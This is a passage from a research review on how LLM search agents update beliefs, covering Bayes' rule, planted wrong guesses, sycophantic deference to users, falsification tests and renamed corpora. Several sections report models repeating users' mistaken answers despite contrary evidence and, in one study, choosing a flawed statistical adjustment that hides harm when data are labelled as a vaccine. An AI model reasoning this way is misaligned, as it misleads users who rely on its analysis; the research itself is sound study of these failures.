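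$$\frac{P(A \mid E)}{P(B \mid E)} = \frac{P(A)}{P(B)} \times \frac{P(E \mid A)}{P(E \mid B)}$$

The first fraction on the right is the prior odds. The second is how much more likely the evidence is if $A$ is true than if $B$ is.

Suppose a model puts the odds at 9 to 1 that the president of Peru is Vizcarra rather than his successor. It then reads a newspaper that names the successor as president, which the newspaper is four times more likely to do if the successor is in office than if Vizcarra is. The odds become 9 to 4, so the model should still answer "Vizcarra", but with a probability of about 69% instead of 90%. If a second, independent and equally reliable newspaper also names the successor, the odds become 9 to 16 and the model should change its answer.

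One-sided searching distorts this calculation even when the agent judges each page's quality correctly. Suppose the corpus holds six independent pages of equal quality, two naming Vizcarra and four naming his successor. An agent that reads all six gets odds of 9 × 4² to 4⁴, or 144 to 256, which is 9 to 16 again. An agent that searches for Vizcarra's name and finds only the two pages that name him gets 144 to 1. The factor of four is right for a page found by a neutral search. But if a search for "Vizcarra president" finds a page calling him president 95% of the time when he is in office and 90% of the time when he is not, that page should multiply the odds by only 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06.

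People search this way too. Across 21 studies in *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*, Leung and Urminsky (2025) found that people's prior beliefs influence their search terms, and that the narrow results then limit how much they change their minds. Prompting people to correct for this did little. Changing the search engine or chatbot to return broader results worked better.

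Bayes' rule also gives a test that doesn't require knowing the right answer. A rational agent can't expect the next page to make it more confident on average, because if it expected that, it should already be more confident. In the example, suppose the newspaper is right 80% of the time. There is a 26% chance that it names the successor, which lowers the model's confidence in Vizcarra to 69%, and a 74% chance that it names Vizcarra, which raises it to 97%. Weighted by those chances, the average is the 90% the model started with.

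He, Shirado and colleagues (2025) measured this property in *Martingale Score*. They had a separate model rate how strongly a reply favoured a conclusion at its beginning and at its end, then checked whether the starting belief predicted the change. It often did on forecasting questions, debates from a Reddit forum and reviews of research papers, where models tended to move further towards the side they had started on. Models with a stronger tendency to do this, and so a higher score, also made less accurate forecasts. However, a model can also get a high score because its first statement was too cautious. A forecaster who says 60% for events that happen 80% of the time will rightly become more confident as evidence comes in.

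### Counting the same guess twice

A search agent's input includes what it wrote in earlier turns, so a guess from the first turn may still be there when it answers. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) tested how seeing an earlier answer affects a model's next one. They asked Gemma 3 12B, a small open model, to choose between two latitudes for a city, and recorded its confidence. They then gave it advice that supposedly came from another model with a stated accuracy, and let it answer again. Its first answer was visible to it in half of the conditions and blanked out in the rest.

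The model changed its mind 32.5% of the time when its first answer was hidden and 13.1% when it was visible. When the answer was visible and the advice was blank, the model never changed it, and its confidence was about 21 points too high. The model's own answer contained no new information, so a model that treats it as evidence counts its prior twice, which would turn odds of 9 to 1 into 81 to 1.

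The same model overreacted to contrary advice. When it couldn't see its first answer, opposing advice moved its confidence about 2.6 times as far as Bayes' rule requires, while supporting advice moved it by roughly the right amount. When the answer was visible, opposing advice still moved its confidence about twice as far as it should have, after Kumaran and colleagues subtracted the boost from seeing the answer. A model can therefore revise its answers both too little and too much in the same conversation, depending on what is in its input. GPT-4o and o1-preview also tended to keep answers they could see, though all of these models are now old.

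### Three places where the correction gets lost

When a search agent keeps a wrong guess, its final answer alone doesn't show whether it missed the contrary evidence or rejected it. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, published in November 2026, separates the two cases by recording every search result and every document the agent opens.

The researchers wrote 200 small fictional worlds for this test. In one, the question was who wrote the Tannerholt Meridian Tables. Three documents, presented as firsthand records from the time, named Dagny Vantiel, the correct answer. Three later documents named Maren Corvane. The agent could make up to eight tool calls to search for and open documents. In one condition, it received only the question. In another, the user also said they thought the answer was Maren Corvane but weren't sure, and asked the agent to check.

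The table shows how this suggestion affected nine models. The middle columns give the share of worlds in which the agent retrieved and opened at least one document supporting the correct answer, first without the suggestion and then with it. The last column covers only the worlds in which the agent opened such a document.

| Model | Accuracy lost (points) | Retrieved counter-evidence | Opened it | Wrong answer after opening it |
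|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.5 | 76% → 21% | 76% → 21% | 19% → 12% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.0 | 76% → 35% | 76% → 33% | 1% → 0% |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.0 | 76% → 66% | 58% → 26% | 2% → 6% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 21.5 | 76% → 75% | 75% → 68% | 23% → 45% |
| GLM-5 | 21.2 | 76% → 75% | 76% → 74% | 1% → 25% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.2 | 75% → 75% | 75% → 74% | 5% → 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −1.0 | 76% → 76% | 74% → 75% | 0% → 0% |
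| Claude Sonnet 5 | −2.0 | 80% → 81% | 77% → 78% | 1% → 1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | −2.0 | 77% → 79% | 77% → 77% | 0% → 0% |

GPT-5.6 Luna mostly failed to retrieve the counter-evidence. When the user suggested a wrong name, that name appeared in 79% of Luna's queries, compared with 14% when the user suggested nothing. The search tool matched words, so queries containing the name returned documents that also contained it. Luna may prefer supporting evidence, or it may just copy words from the user's message. When it did open a document that supported the correct answer, it rarely repeated the user's mistake. GPT-5.6 Sol behaved similarly.

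Qwen3-Next's search results usually included the counter-evidence, but it often didn't open it. MiniMax M2.5 opened it in about two thirds of the worlds, and then still gave the user's answer 45% of the time. GLM-5 and Haiku 4.5 also lost most of their accuracy after opening the right documents.

MiniMax's behaviour is more reasonable than it looks. Each world had three documents on each side, so a reader who gave them equal weight would have only the user's opinion to decide between them. The correct answer depends on trusting firsthand records over later ones. An agent that misses this distinction is misjudging sources rather than refusing to give up a belief.

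The study detected no loss of accuracy in Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 or Opus 5. For Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 5, the results rule out an effect larger than 5 points in either direction. The researchers left a tenth model, Claude Fable 5, out of this comparison because it returned so many empty responses.

### When reading more makes the answer worse

The researchers then kept the user's wrong suggestion and added one of two instructions to the system prompt of six models. The first was for the agent to search for evidence against its leading hypothesis before answering, and the second was for it to open at least one source for each candidate answer it had seen.

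| Model | Search against the hypothesis: accuracy / opened counter-evidence | Read both sides: accuracy / opened counter-evidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | +30.0 / +34.0 | +16.5 / +20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +40.0 / +39.5 | +21.0 / +21.0 |
| Qwen3-Next | +23.0 / +22.5 | +1.5 / +4.0 |
| GLM-5 | +30.1 / +1.5 | +11.2 / +0.5 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | −10.5 / +7.0 | −12.5 / +4.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −1.0 / +0.5 | −2.0 / −1.0 |

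When instructed to search for evidence against the hypothesis, Sol recovered almost all of the 42 points it had lost. GLM-5 also became much more accurate, although it opened counter-evidence hardly more often than before, so the instruction must have affected something else, perhaps how it weighed what it read. MiniMax opened more counter-evidence but gave more wrong answers. It may already have moved to the correct answer in some worlds, so that the instruction sent it looking for evidence against that answer. The researchers describe these tests as exploratory and don't explain MiniMax's decline.

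The weaker results for reading both sides make sense for an agent like Luna, because an instruction to open a source for every candidate "you have seen" can't help with a candidate that never appears in the search results.

### Result order and dead ends

An agent can also pick up a wrong idea from the first document it reads. In a separate set of worlds, the first page of results contained one document supporting the right answer, one supporting the wrong answer and one irrelevant document. The researchers changed only the order of the first two. Putting the wrong one first increased wrong answers in nine of the ten models, by between 7.6 points for GLM-5 and 66 for MiniMax M2.5. For Fable 5, missing responses made even the direction of the effect uncertain. When the researchers supplied all the relevant documents in full and removed the search tool, order made a detectable difference only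 for Qwen3-Next, at 7.5 points.

The limit of three tool calls partly explains this gap, because after one search the agents could open at most two documents. When the wrong document came first, Opus 5 never gave the wrong answer in the 58 worlds where it opened the document supporting the right one. In the other 142 worlds, it gave the wrong answer 43% of the time, or 37% after the researchers removed scoring errors they had found. MiniMax gave the wrong answer in 66% of worlds even after opening the right document. Many models also declined to choose between the two names. GLM-5 did so in 89% of trials, which limits how large its order effect could be.

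The study's last experiment gave agents a record of ten earlier steps that followed a false trail. When the question was which organisation the curator of the Norwick Trials had founded, the steps investigated the organising committee without success. A control record had the same length and format but contained only irrelevant searches. Qwen3-Next switched to a productive line of search in every world when it had no history, in 87% when it had the irrelevant history, and in only 23.5% when it had the false trail. Seven other models switched 3.6 to 17.4 percentage points less often with the false trail than with the irrelevant history. MiniMax, the model most sensitive to result order, showed no effect.

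Researchers often attribute this behaviour in people to a reluctance to abandon work they have already put effort into. That explanation doesn't fit here, because describing the earlier steps as the agent's own work or as someone else's made no detectable difference. The agent seems to decide where to look next based on the mistaken steps themselves.

### Belief or deference?

The planted guess came from the user, so the experiment may measure how far agents defer to users rather than how firmly they hold beliefs. Deferring can also be useful, since accuracy rose by 2 to 30.5 points when the user suggested the correct author.

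*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* argues that models defer to a user's false belief as part of the general process by which they revise answers given new information. It finds that the internal components behind this deference also matter for other kinds of updating. Training a model to ignore its users' mistakes could therefore make it worse at accepting their corrections. *BASIL* (2025) proposes a Bayesian way to separate sycophancy from rational updating, by measuring how far a model's shift exceeds a rational response to what the user said.

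*Cognitive Bias Signatures* also included a condition in which the user gave no opinion and the agent had to state its own hypothesis before searching. The effects were smaller and less consistent, ranging from a loss of 6 points to a gain of 9.5. The only clear effect was GLM-5's gain. But the worlds were fictional, so the agents had no relevant memories and little reason to guess the wrong name that the documents supported. The result is therefore weak evidence about models that begin with a real but mistaken memory.

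### Replaying the model's own mistake

In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026) used guesses that came from the models' own weights. They asked four open models the 830 questions in BrowseComp-Plus without giving them any documents, and kept the wrong answers. They then asked each question again with extracts of up to 3,000 words that included the correct answer. In some conditions, they put the wrong answer before the extracts, either as the model's own earlier reply ("The answer is …") or as a claim by a user who was certain of it and asked for confirmation.

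The table shows how much accuracy changed compared with the same extracts and no inserted answer.

| Model | Own earlier reply | Insistent user |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 0.0 | −3.5 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | −16.1 | −32.9 |
| Gemma 4 | −1.1 | −2.4 |
| gpt-oss-120b | −2.0 | −12.6 |

Nemotron's accuracy fell from 73.2% to 57.2% when its earlier mistake appeared as its own reply, and to 40.3% when the user insisted on the mistake, which it then repeated 49.1% of the time. gpt-oss-120b also lost accuracy, but among the questions it had answered correctly without the inserted claim, it declined to answer more often (34 cases) than it adopted the claim (19). Some of these refusals may just mean that it couldn't confirm what the user had asked it to confirm.

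Restating the guess in the conversation caused these losses, since each model had the same weights in both conditions. Without the restatement, all four models corrected most of their closed-book errors once they had the extracts, and three corrected well over 90% of them. A mistaken memory alone therefore did little to block correction here. But the questions are obscure and many of the wrong answers were probably weak guesses, so a firmly held belief might survive even without being restated.

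Restating a guess had more influence when the extracts were on the right subject but didn't contain the answer. Gemma declined to answer 383 such questions when the conversation contained no guess. When the conversation included its own earlier answer, it repeated that answer for 160 of them. The earlier answer added no new evidence, so this looks like the double counting that Kumaran and colleagues observed.

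### When the agent has to find the evidence itself

Pagadala and colleagues also let Qwen3.5 and Nemotron search when answering 100 of the questions. Including a tentative wrong guess in the conversation raised the share of answers naming that guess from 2% to 10% for Qwen3.5 and from 3% to 21% for Nemotron. Accuracy fell from 29% to 26% for Qwen3.5 but rose from 13% to 19% for Nemotron, so the added answers naming the guess seem mainly to have replaced other failures, not correct answers.

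The guess hardly changed which pages Qwen3.5 retrieved. Its results with the guess differed from those of an ordinary run about as much as two ordinary runs differed from each other. GPT-5.6 Luna's searches, by contrast, changed drastically. The Qwen3.5 test used BrowseComp questions, which contain many clues to search for besides the suggested name, and a search tool that compared meanings instead of matching words. Either difference, or the choice of model, could have weakened the effect.

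Better search results alone did not fix the problem. When each search returned 20 results instead of five, with the wrong guess still in place, the share of pages containing the answer that the agents found rose by 8.6 percentage points, but accuracy rose by only half a point (95% interval −5 to 6). In a smaller experiment with about 25 questions per model, the researchers put a page with the answer at the top of the first results, but the agents opened a decisive source in only 36% to 46% of runs.

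Putting the decisive passage into the model's input worked much better. Compared with an irrelevant passage, it raised accuracy by 51.0 points for Qwen3.5 and 22.4 for Nemotron. Nemotron gained less mainly because it often failed to stop searching. In 19 of 51 runs, it had the passage from the start but searched until it reached the limit of 20 rounds, then returned no answer even when prompted for one. Its reasoning was turned off in this experiment, which may have contributed. When it gave an answer the scorer could read, it was right 21 times out of 26.

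They also tried instructing the model to treat any proposed answer as a hypothesis and check it against the evidence. With this instruction, Nemotron gave 29 correct answers out of 72 instead of 31, repeated the wrong guess 10 times instead of 12, and declined to answer 13 times instead of twice. Half of these prompts contained no decisive evidence, so declining more often was arguably an improvement.

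One check shows how easily a scoring program can create a false effect. The program scored a small model as correct on 154 of 400 questions when no wrong guess was present and on none of 400 when one was, although every answer was correct. The prompt had asked for a citation marker, which the program treated as part of the answer. The model added the marker after its answer more often when the guess was present, so the program scored more of those correct answers as wrong.

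### A reasonable prior or a filtered analysis

The researchers in these experiments judged agents by whether they reached the right answer. This measure can't distinguish an agent that starts with a strong belief and weighs the evidence fairly from one that picks evidence to suit its belief, since both may reach the same wrong conclusion. *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (Yang, 2026) describes an experiment designed to tell them apart. The agents analysed data files without web access, but like search agents, they decided what to examine and when to stop.

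Yang created health records for 20,000 fictional people and asked four agents whether an exposure caused throat cancer. The numbers stayed the same, but the exposure was labeled as alcohol, COVID-19 vaccination or an unnamed "Exposure X". Beforehand, he asked each agent repeatedly which of these was more likely to cause the disease. All four ranked alcohol highest and vaccination lowest.

In the first set of data, the exposure was harmful. A sound analysis adjusts for differences between people before the exposure and gives an odds ratio of about 1.8 to 1.9, where 1 means no effect. An agent could also mistakenly adjust for doctor's visits and medicines recorded after the exposure. The exposure may have influenced these, and adjusting for them made the harm look smaller or disappear. Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GLM-5.2 found harm more often when the exposure was labelled alcohol,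 by 84, 70 and 88 percentage points respectively.

A fair-minded analyst could produce such a gap, since it takes stronger evidence to show that a vaccine causes throat cancer than that alcohol does. The analyst might also believe that later doctor's visits should be treated differently in a vaccine study. Yang therefore created a second set of data that reversed the pattern. The exposure had no effect, the sound analysis found none, and the mistaken adjustment made the exposure look harmful. An agent that chose its method because of its beliefs about vaccines should choose the same method in both sets, while an agent that chose it because of the result should switch.

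The table shows how often each agent based its final answer on the mistaken adjustment.

| Agent | Exposure harmful: alcohol / vaccine | Exposure harmless: alcohol / vaccine |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6% / 66% | 0% / 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0% / 8% | 12% / 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 40% / 72% | 20% / 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |

With the vaccine label, Claude chose the mistaken adjustment in 66% of runs when it made harm disappear and never when it created harm. For GLM-5.2, the rates were 72% and zero. The label also affected how long Claude kept working. When the exposure was harmful, Claude ran 4.5 more commands after first running the sound analysis if the label was vaccination, compared with about one if it was alcohol. This difference almost disappeared when the exposure was harmless.

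Even this pattern has a Bayesian defence. An analyst who isn't sure which method is valid can treat an absurd result as a sign that the method has failed, and would then choose different methods for the two sets of data. The strength of this defence depends on how much doubt about the method was reasonable. According to the data dictionary, the visits and medicines were recorded during follow-up, and adjusting for the consequences of an exposure is a well-known error. Yang calls the evidence of motivated reasoning "suggestive". Whatever the agent's reasons, a reader who takes its estimate as a summary of the data and combines it with what they already know about vaccines will count the prior twice.

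Clearer instructions helped GLM-5.2. With the vaccine label and data showing harm, it originally found harm in 12% of runs. This rose to 28% when the prompt specified the total effect of the exposure, and to 46% when the files also stated that the visits and medicines came after the exposure. With the alcohol label, it found harm in every run, so a 54-point gap remained.

GPT-5.6 Sol was the most consistent agent here, and its reasoning often showed it applying a fixed rule regardless of the result. It still found election fraud more often when identical returns were labeled as Venezuelan rather than American. It also lost 42 points when a user suggested a wrong author in the fictional worlds, so a model's resistance to one kind of bias is poor evidence that it resists others.

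### Choosing a test that could fail

To correct a wrong guess, an agent has to look for evidence that could contradict it. If it guesses that Vizcarra is the president of Peru, searching for "Vizcarra president" is a weak test, while searching for "who succeeded Vizcarra" could quickly show that the guess is out of date. In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) studied this choice of test using a number game that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in 1960.

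The player sees three numbers that fit a hidden rule, such as 12, −36, −36. It alternates between guessing the rule and proposing three new numbers, and learns whether those numbers fit. Suppose it guesses that the last two numbers must be equal. If it tries 2, 4, 4 and then 4, 6, 6, it gets a "yes" both times and learns little. If it tries 2, 4, 6, which doesn't fit its guess, another "yes" shows the guess is wrong. The real rule might be that all the numbers are even.

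Across eleven models, most tests fitted the model's current guess. Qwen3-32B in its reasoning mode proposed 14 tests that contradicted its guess for every 100 that fitted it. Models that tried to disprove their guesses more often tended to find the rule more often. Either of two techniques that help people raised Qwen3-32B's success rate from 41% to about 60%. In one, the player picks a feature of the last example and tries its opposite. In the other, the player proposes two rules at once, one for the numbers that fit and one for those that don't.

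The paper reports an average improvement from 42% to 56%. In its results table, these figures match the averages for the six models that reasoned before answering. The five models tested without reasoning averaged about 19% at baseline, 25% with the first technique and 13% with the second.

A test that fits the guess can still be useful because, as Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha pointed out in 1987, it can refute a guess that is too broad. If the player guesses "all even" and the rule is "all end in 6", then trying 2, 4, 8 gets a "no". Jhaveri and colleagues reply that their hidden rules were generally broad, but the test set included narrow ones, such as three cube numbers. Their results also show that success doesn't depend only on the ratio. Turning on reasoning raised Qwen3-32B's success rate from 33% to 41%, even though the model tried to break its guesses much less often.

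Models can learn the habit so that they don't need a reminder in each prompt. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on games it had played while instructed to try opposites. It then did better at a different puzzle, working out which objects switch on a machine, and at correcting its mistakes in mathematics. With up to five retries after a wrong answer, it solved 60% of problems from the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, compared with 33% before the training. The larger Qwen3-32B improved from 73% to 80%, a difference small enough to be chance.

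## Searching a corpus in which every name has been changed

Giving a model a passage that contradicts its memory tests how firmly it sticks to that memory, but not how much the memory helps it search. Measuring that help requires a corpus that the model remembers nothing about but that is otherwise no harder to search. A model remembers little about recent events, but questions about those events may be harder for other reasons. Changing the names in a corpus while keeping the facts is a cleaner method.

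### Two versions of one world

In *SYNTHWORLDS*, Gu, Bhat and colleagues (2025) used a language model to turn 161,000 facts from Wikidata into two corpora of 6,290 encyclopedia-style pages each. The corpora have the same links and almost the same sentences, but one uses real names and the other uses invented ones. For example, Geoffrey Hinton becomes Caleb Ardent and Toronto becomes Metrovale.

The new names keep the clues a reader would expect. A city gets a name that sounds like a city, and the University of Toronto becomes the University of Metrovale. All dates shift forward by 39 years, which preserves the intervals between them. Words such as "actor" and "university" stay the same, so general knowledge about what actors and universities do still applies.

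The model first wrote each page with invented names, and a later step replaced them with the real ones. If it had started with the real names, it might have added facts from memory, such as something about Vienna on a page about Austria. To test whether the invented names hid the real subjects, the researchers told GPT-5-mini that the names were false, asked it to guess the real subject of each page, and removed every page whose subject it guessed correctly.

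A few flaws remain. Moving the dates puts some events in the future. For example, on the page for Mumbai, renamed Crescendo, the city joins a network in 2058. One of the sample questions with real names also mentions Arathon, which seems to be an invented place name left in by mistake.

Longpre and colleagues swapped names to contradict what a model had memorized. No model has memorized where Caleb Ardent worked, so the invented corpus here has nothing to contradict.

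### One question in both versions

Answering "Who is the namesake of the city where Ryan Reynolds was born?" takes two steps. One page gives his birthplace as Vancouver, and another gives George Vancouver as the city's namesake. In the corpus with changed names, the question is about Derek Veylan, who was born in Metronis, a city named after Altheon Metronis.

If a search returns the first page but not the second, a model can supply the missing step from memory when the names are real, but with invented names it can at best guess that the namesake was called Metronis.

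### The knowledge advantage gap

Gu and colleagues define the *knowledge advantage gap* as

$$\mathrm{KA} = P_R - P_S$$

where $P_R$ is a model's score with real names and $P_S$ is its score on the same tasks with invented ones. For questions, they used the F1 score, which gives partial credit for shared words. For example, "Vancouver" gets 67 out of 100 when the expected answer is "George Vancouver".

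They wrote 1,200 pairs of questions, each needing two to four documents, and tested four models in four conditions. In the first, closed-book, the model received no documents. In the second, it received the results of one search that used the question as the query. In the third, it alternated between reasoning and retrieval for up to ten steps. In the last, it received every document it needed, plus enough irrelevant ones to make ten. The table gives the scores with real and invented names, and the gap between them in brackets.

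| Condition | GPT-5-mini | Gemini 2.0 Flash | gpt-oss-20b | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-book | 21.6 / 0.2 (21.4) | 19.4 / 0.6 (18.8) | 17.1 / 1.6 (15.5) | 21.6 / 1.8 (19.8) |
| One retrieval | 49.8 / 24.4 (25.4) | 37.3 / 17.2 (20.1) | 41.0 / 20.2 (20.8) | 43.5 / 22.1 (21.5) |
| Retrieval and reasoning | 54.3 / 38.1 (16.2) | 46.8 / 38.3 (8.5) | 30.7 / 18.4 (12.3) | 38.3 / 23.6 (14.7) |
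| All documents supplied | 88.1 / 90.1 (−2.0) | 75.4 / 80.3 (−4.9) | 66.4 / 76.7 (−10.3) | 73.6 / 82.8 (−9.2) |

The near-zero closed-book scores show that the invented names removed the help from memory. *MemGym* (2026), a test of how well agents retain what they read, reports a similar result. Models initially scored 0.70 to 0.85 without the retained information the task was supposed to require. After the researchers replaced real names and numbers and fixed some other faults, the average fell to 0.113.

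One round of retrieval helped with both real and invented names, but it helped more with real ones, so the gap between the two scores widened for all four models. Alternating retrieval with reasoning narrowed the gap. For GPT-5-mini and Gemini, it narrowed because their scores with invented names rose by 14 and 21 points. The two gpt-oss models struggled with the required format, and their gaps narrowed mainly because they did worse with real names, which isn't evidence that they searched better.

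When the models had all the documents, they did slightly to considerably better with invented names than with real ones. So in this test, unfamiliar names did not make documents harder to read, and real names helped only when a model might be missing a document it needed.

Part of the advantage comes from the search. With one retrieval, the first five results included 56% of the needed documents in the real version and 45% in the invented one. Gu and colleagues call retrieval quality a main driver of the gap. But memory probably also fills in for documents that the search misses, as in the Vancouver example. When Gemini alternated retrieval with reasoning, the share of needed documents it found differed by only 3 points between the versions, while its scores differed by 8.5. A single missing page can make a whole answer wrong, which might explain some of the larger difference in scores. Giving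 a model the same incomplete set of pages in both versions would show how much of the gap comes from memory.

### The index may be to blame

When the system retrieves only once, it uses the question itself as the query, so the answering model has no influence over the search. The 11-point difference in documents found must therefore come from the retriever.

That retriever, HippoRAG 2, depends on language models too. One extracts names and facts from the corpus for the index, and another turns text into vectors. Either could handle "Vancouver" better than "Metronis". Gu and colleagues acknowledge that such retrievers may not generalise well to unfamiliar material. *Dynamic Injection of Entity Knowledge into Dense Retrievers* (2025) describes the same weakness with rare real names and attributes it to the language models inside the retrievers.

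The result therefore doesn't show that a model writes worse queries about things it doesn't know. Repeating the test with a retriever that only matches words would be a useful check, since "Metronis" is as good a search term as "Vancouver". If the difference in documents found then disappeared, an engineer could remove that part of the gap by replacing the index, without changing the model.

Fictional corpora without a matching real version are even harder to interpret. In *ReSeek*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2025) rewrote questions from seven benchmarks with invented names, changing Taylor Swift to Lila Starling, for example. They had GPT-5 write pages to go with the questions and mixed these pages into a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. Their best agent, built on the small model Qwen2.5-7B, got 6.1% of the rewritten questions right, compared with 18.5% to 64.0% on the original benchmarks.

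Memory appears to have a much larger effect here, but the new pages also stated new facts. No condition gave the agent the right page directly, so it may have failed to find the pages or to use them. Li and colleagues take the nearly identical score of a 3-billion-parameter version, 5.9%, as a sign that the test measures reasoning separately from stored knowledge. However, two agents that fail nearly every question will have similar scores whatever the test measures.

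Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) tested whether pages could be retrieved when they built *SearchGym*, a corpus of about 3,600 fictional pages. They wrote 15 queries for each link between two pages and kept the link only if at least five of the queries found the page it led to. The corpus has no real counterpart, so it can't be used to measure the gap between real and renamed versions. Applying the same check to both halves of a paired corpus would remove much of the doubt about the index.

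### Following links without a search engine

In the second task in the study by Gu and colleagues, an agent has no retriever and must click links to get from one page, such as Geoffrey Hinton's, to another, such as Ryan Reynolds's. It can go back, and it has 30 steps, although the shortest route never takes more than 11. In one condition the agent sees only the links on each page, and in the other it can also read the text. The table shows how often six models reached the target on 1,000 pairs of pages.

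| Model | Links only: real / invented (gap) | With page text: real / invented (gap) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 50.8% / 19.8% (31.0) | 52.3% / 30.6% (21.7) |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 45.3% / 17.4% (27.9) | 49.4% / 31.6% (17.8) |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 43.6% / 16.2% (27.4) | 45.4% / 28.5% (16.9) |
| gpt-oss-120b | 39.9% / 16.2% (23.7) | 45.6% / 30.3% (15.3) |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 36.1% / 15.6% (20.5) | 41.5% / 28.0% (13.5) |
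| gpt-oss-20b | 28.6% / 13.2% (15.4) | 31.5% / 22.4% (9.1) |

Page text raised the agents' success by 9 to 14 points with invented names, which the models had no memory of, but by less than 6 points with real ones. The agents still did 9 to 22 points better with real names, even though they could read matching pages in both versions. A model that knows Hinton and Reynolds are both Canadian has a reason to try the link to the University of Toronto, but the name "University of Metrovale" gives it no reason to expect a link to Derek Veylan. The task involves no index, so these results are better evidence than the question-answering scores that knowledge helps an agent choose what to open.

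Gu and colleagues also counted how often the models' written reasoning included something that had not yet appeared on any page. For instance, one model navigating to the Brussels metropolitan area wrote that Ghent is in Belgium, although no page so far had mentioned Belgium. When the models saw only links, this happened in 48% of GPT-5-mini's steps and 60% of Gemini's. When they also saw page text, the rates fell to 35% and 15%.

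These counts show that the models used outside knowledge in their reasoning, but they don't measure how much it affected their clicks. Gemini's rate fell by three quarters when it could read the pages, yet its gap shrank by only 7 points. GPT-5-mini's rate fell by about a quarter, and its gap shrank by 9 points.

*LLM-WikiRace Benchmark* (Ziomek, Bankes and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on a similar game with real Wikipedia pages, and separately asked them whether one page links directly to another. Among models without special training in reasoning, those that answered better also reached more targets. Reasoning models did up to 20 points better than this knowledge predicted. The researchers conclude that knowledge is necessary up to a threshold, beyond which planning matters more. The best model, Gemini 3.1, completed 96% of the easy games and 29% of the hard ones, but without an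 invented version we can't tell how much its results depended on memory. In the paired test, Kimi-K2-Thinking had almost the same gap as Kimi-K2-Instruct, so training in reasoning does not automatically make up for missing knowledge.

### Real names that a model doesn't know

An agent can also lack knowledge of things that exist. In *Avoiding What Your Teacher Already Knows*, Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026) generated questions by following connections between real people, places and things. They did this once without restrictions and once using only those the model labelled as unfamiliar to it. Each model then searched for the answers.

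| Model | Turns per question: unrestricted → unfamiliar | Correct: unrestricted → unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 24.0 → 32.3 | 76.9% → 64.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 39.2 → 40.1 | 77.0% → 71.5% |
| Kimi-K3 | 25.5 → 31.0 | 96.4% → 95.4% |

Kimi-K3, the strongest of the three, lost only about a point of accuracy but took 22% more turns. Missing knowledge may mostly slow a capable agent down. But the two sets of questions are not matched pairs, and the web probably has less about obscure subjects, which would make the search harder for anyone.

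The models' reports of what they know are also only roughly accurate. In a separate test without tools, Kimi-K3 answered 84% of questions correctly when it reported being familiar with the starting point and 57% when it reported being unfamiliar with it.

### Do newer models read invented names equally well?

The finding that models read invented names at least as well as real ones came from models that are now old. In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) tested nine models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, on the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles about famous subjects such as the Apollo programme. They wrote 12 questions for each text and made ten fictitious versions of it. They changed the numbers and dates as well as the names, with rules to keep each text consistent. For example, if a text mentions 14 casualties, 9 injured and 5 dead, the new numbers must also add up.

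Although the models were always given the text, all nine did worse on the fictitious versions, by 1.3 to 5.3 points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 95.7% to 92.3%, so it made almost 80% more errors. The difference for gpt-oss-20b was 3.1 points at the lowest reasoning setting and 4.4 at the highest, so more reasoning did not remove it.

The models' age can't explain why this result differs from the earlier one, because both studies tested two of the same models. The table shows those two models' scores with real and invented names when they were given all the text they needed.

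| Model | Gu and colleagues | Tighidet and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 66.4 / 76.7 | 90.8% / 87.7% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 73.6 / 82.8 | 93.7% / 90.3% |

A likely reason is that the models' memory led them away from the expected answer in one study and toward it in the other. Gu and colleagues suggest that what the models remembered about real names distracted them from the documents. Some of this "distraction" may be correct knowledge. One of their sample questions leads to the German emperor William I and asks which conflict he took part in. The expected answer is the Napoleonic Wars, but a model that has learned about his life could reasonably answer the Franco-Prussian War and get no credit. With invented names, a model can find the answer only in the documents.

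Tighidet and colleagues used real Wikipedia text about famous subjects, so the models had probably learned many of the answers in training. The pattern of losses fits this explanation. On reasoning questions whose answers changed with the names and numbers, every model did 6.5 to 8.1 points worse. On those whose answers stayed the same, the change ranged from a loss of 6.0 points to a gain of 1.5, and only three models had a statistically significant loss. If unfamiliar names simply made a text harder to follow, scores should have fallen on both kinds of question. Mistakes in the automatically generated answers could also produce this pattern, since they would affect only the answers that changed.

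Tighidet and colleagues doubt that models skip the reasoning and recall an answer, because only 1.0% to 3.2% of the wrong answers to reasoning questions about fictitious texts matched the real fact. But recall is least likely with fictitious texts. Little in a text about an invented space programme would prompt a model to recall Apollo, so models could still be answering partly from memory when the text is about Apollo itself.

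*On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models* (2026) also found that familiar names can help or hurt. Anonymising the input lowered performance more on RGB, which tests how models use retrieved passages, than on any other benchmark tested. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, none of the five models got worse and some improved. The paper suggests that names in those questions often lead models to recall false information.

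Changing only some of the names can reduce accuracy more than changing them all. When Tighidet and colleagues replaced a growing share of the names and numbers in each text, accuracy fell until they had replaced about half, then partly recovered as they replaced the rest. A partly changed text contains false statements about things the model knows, so the model's memory again interferes with its reading of the text.

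## Searching a corpus that contradicts the model

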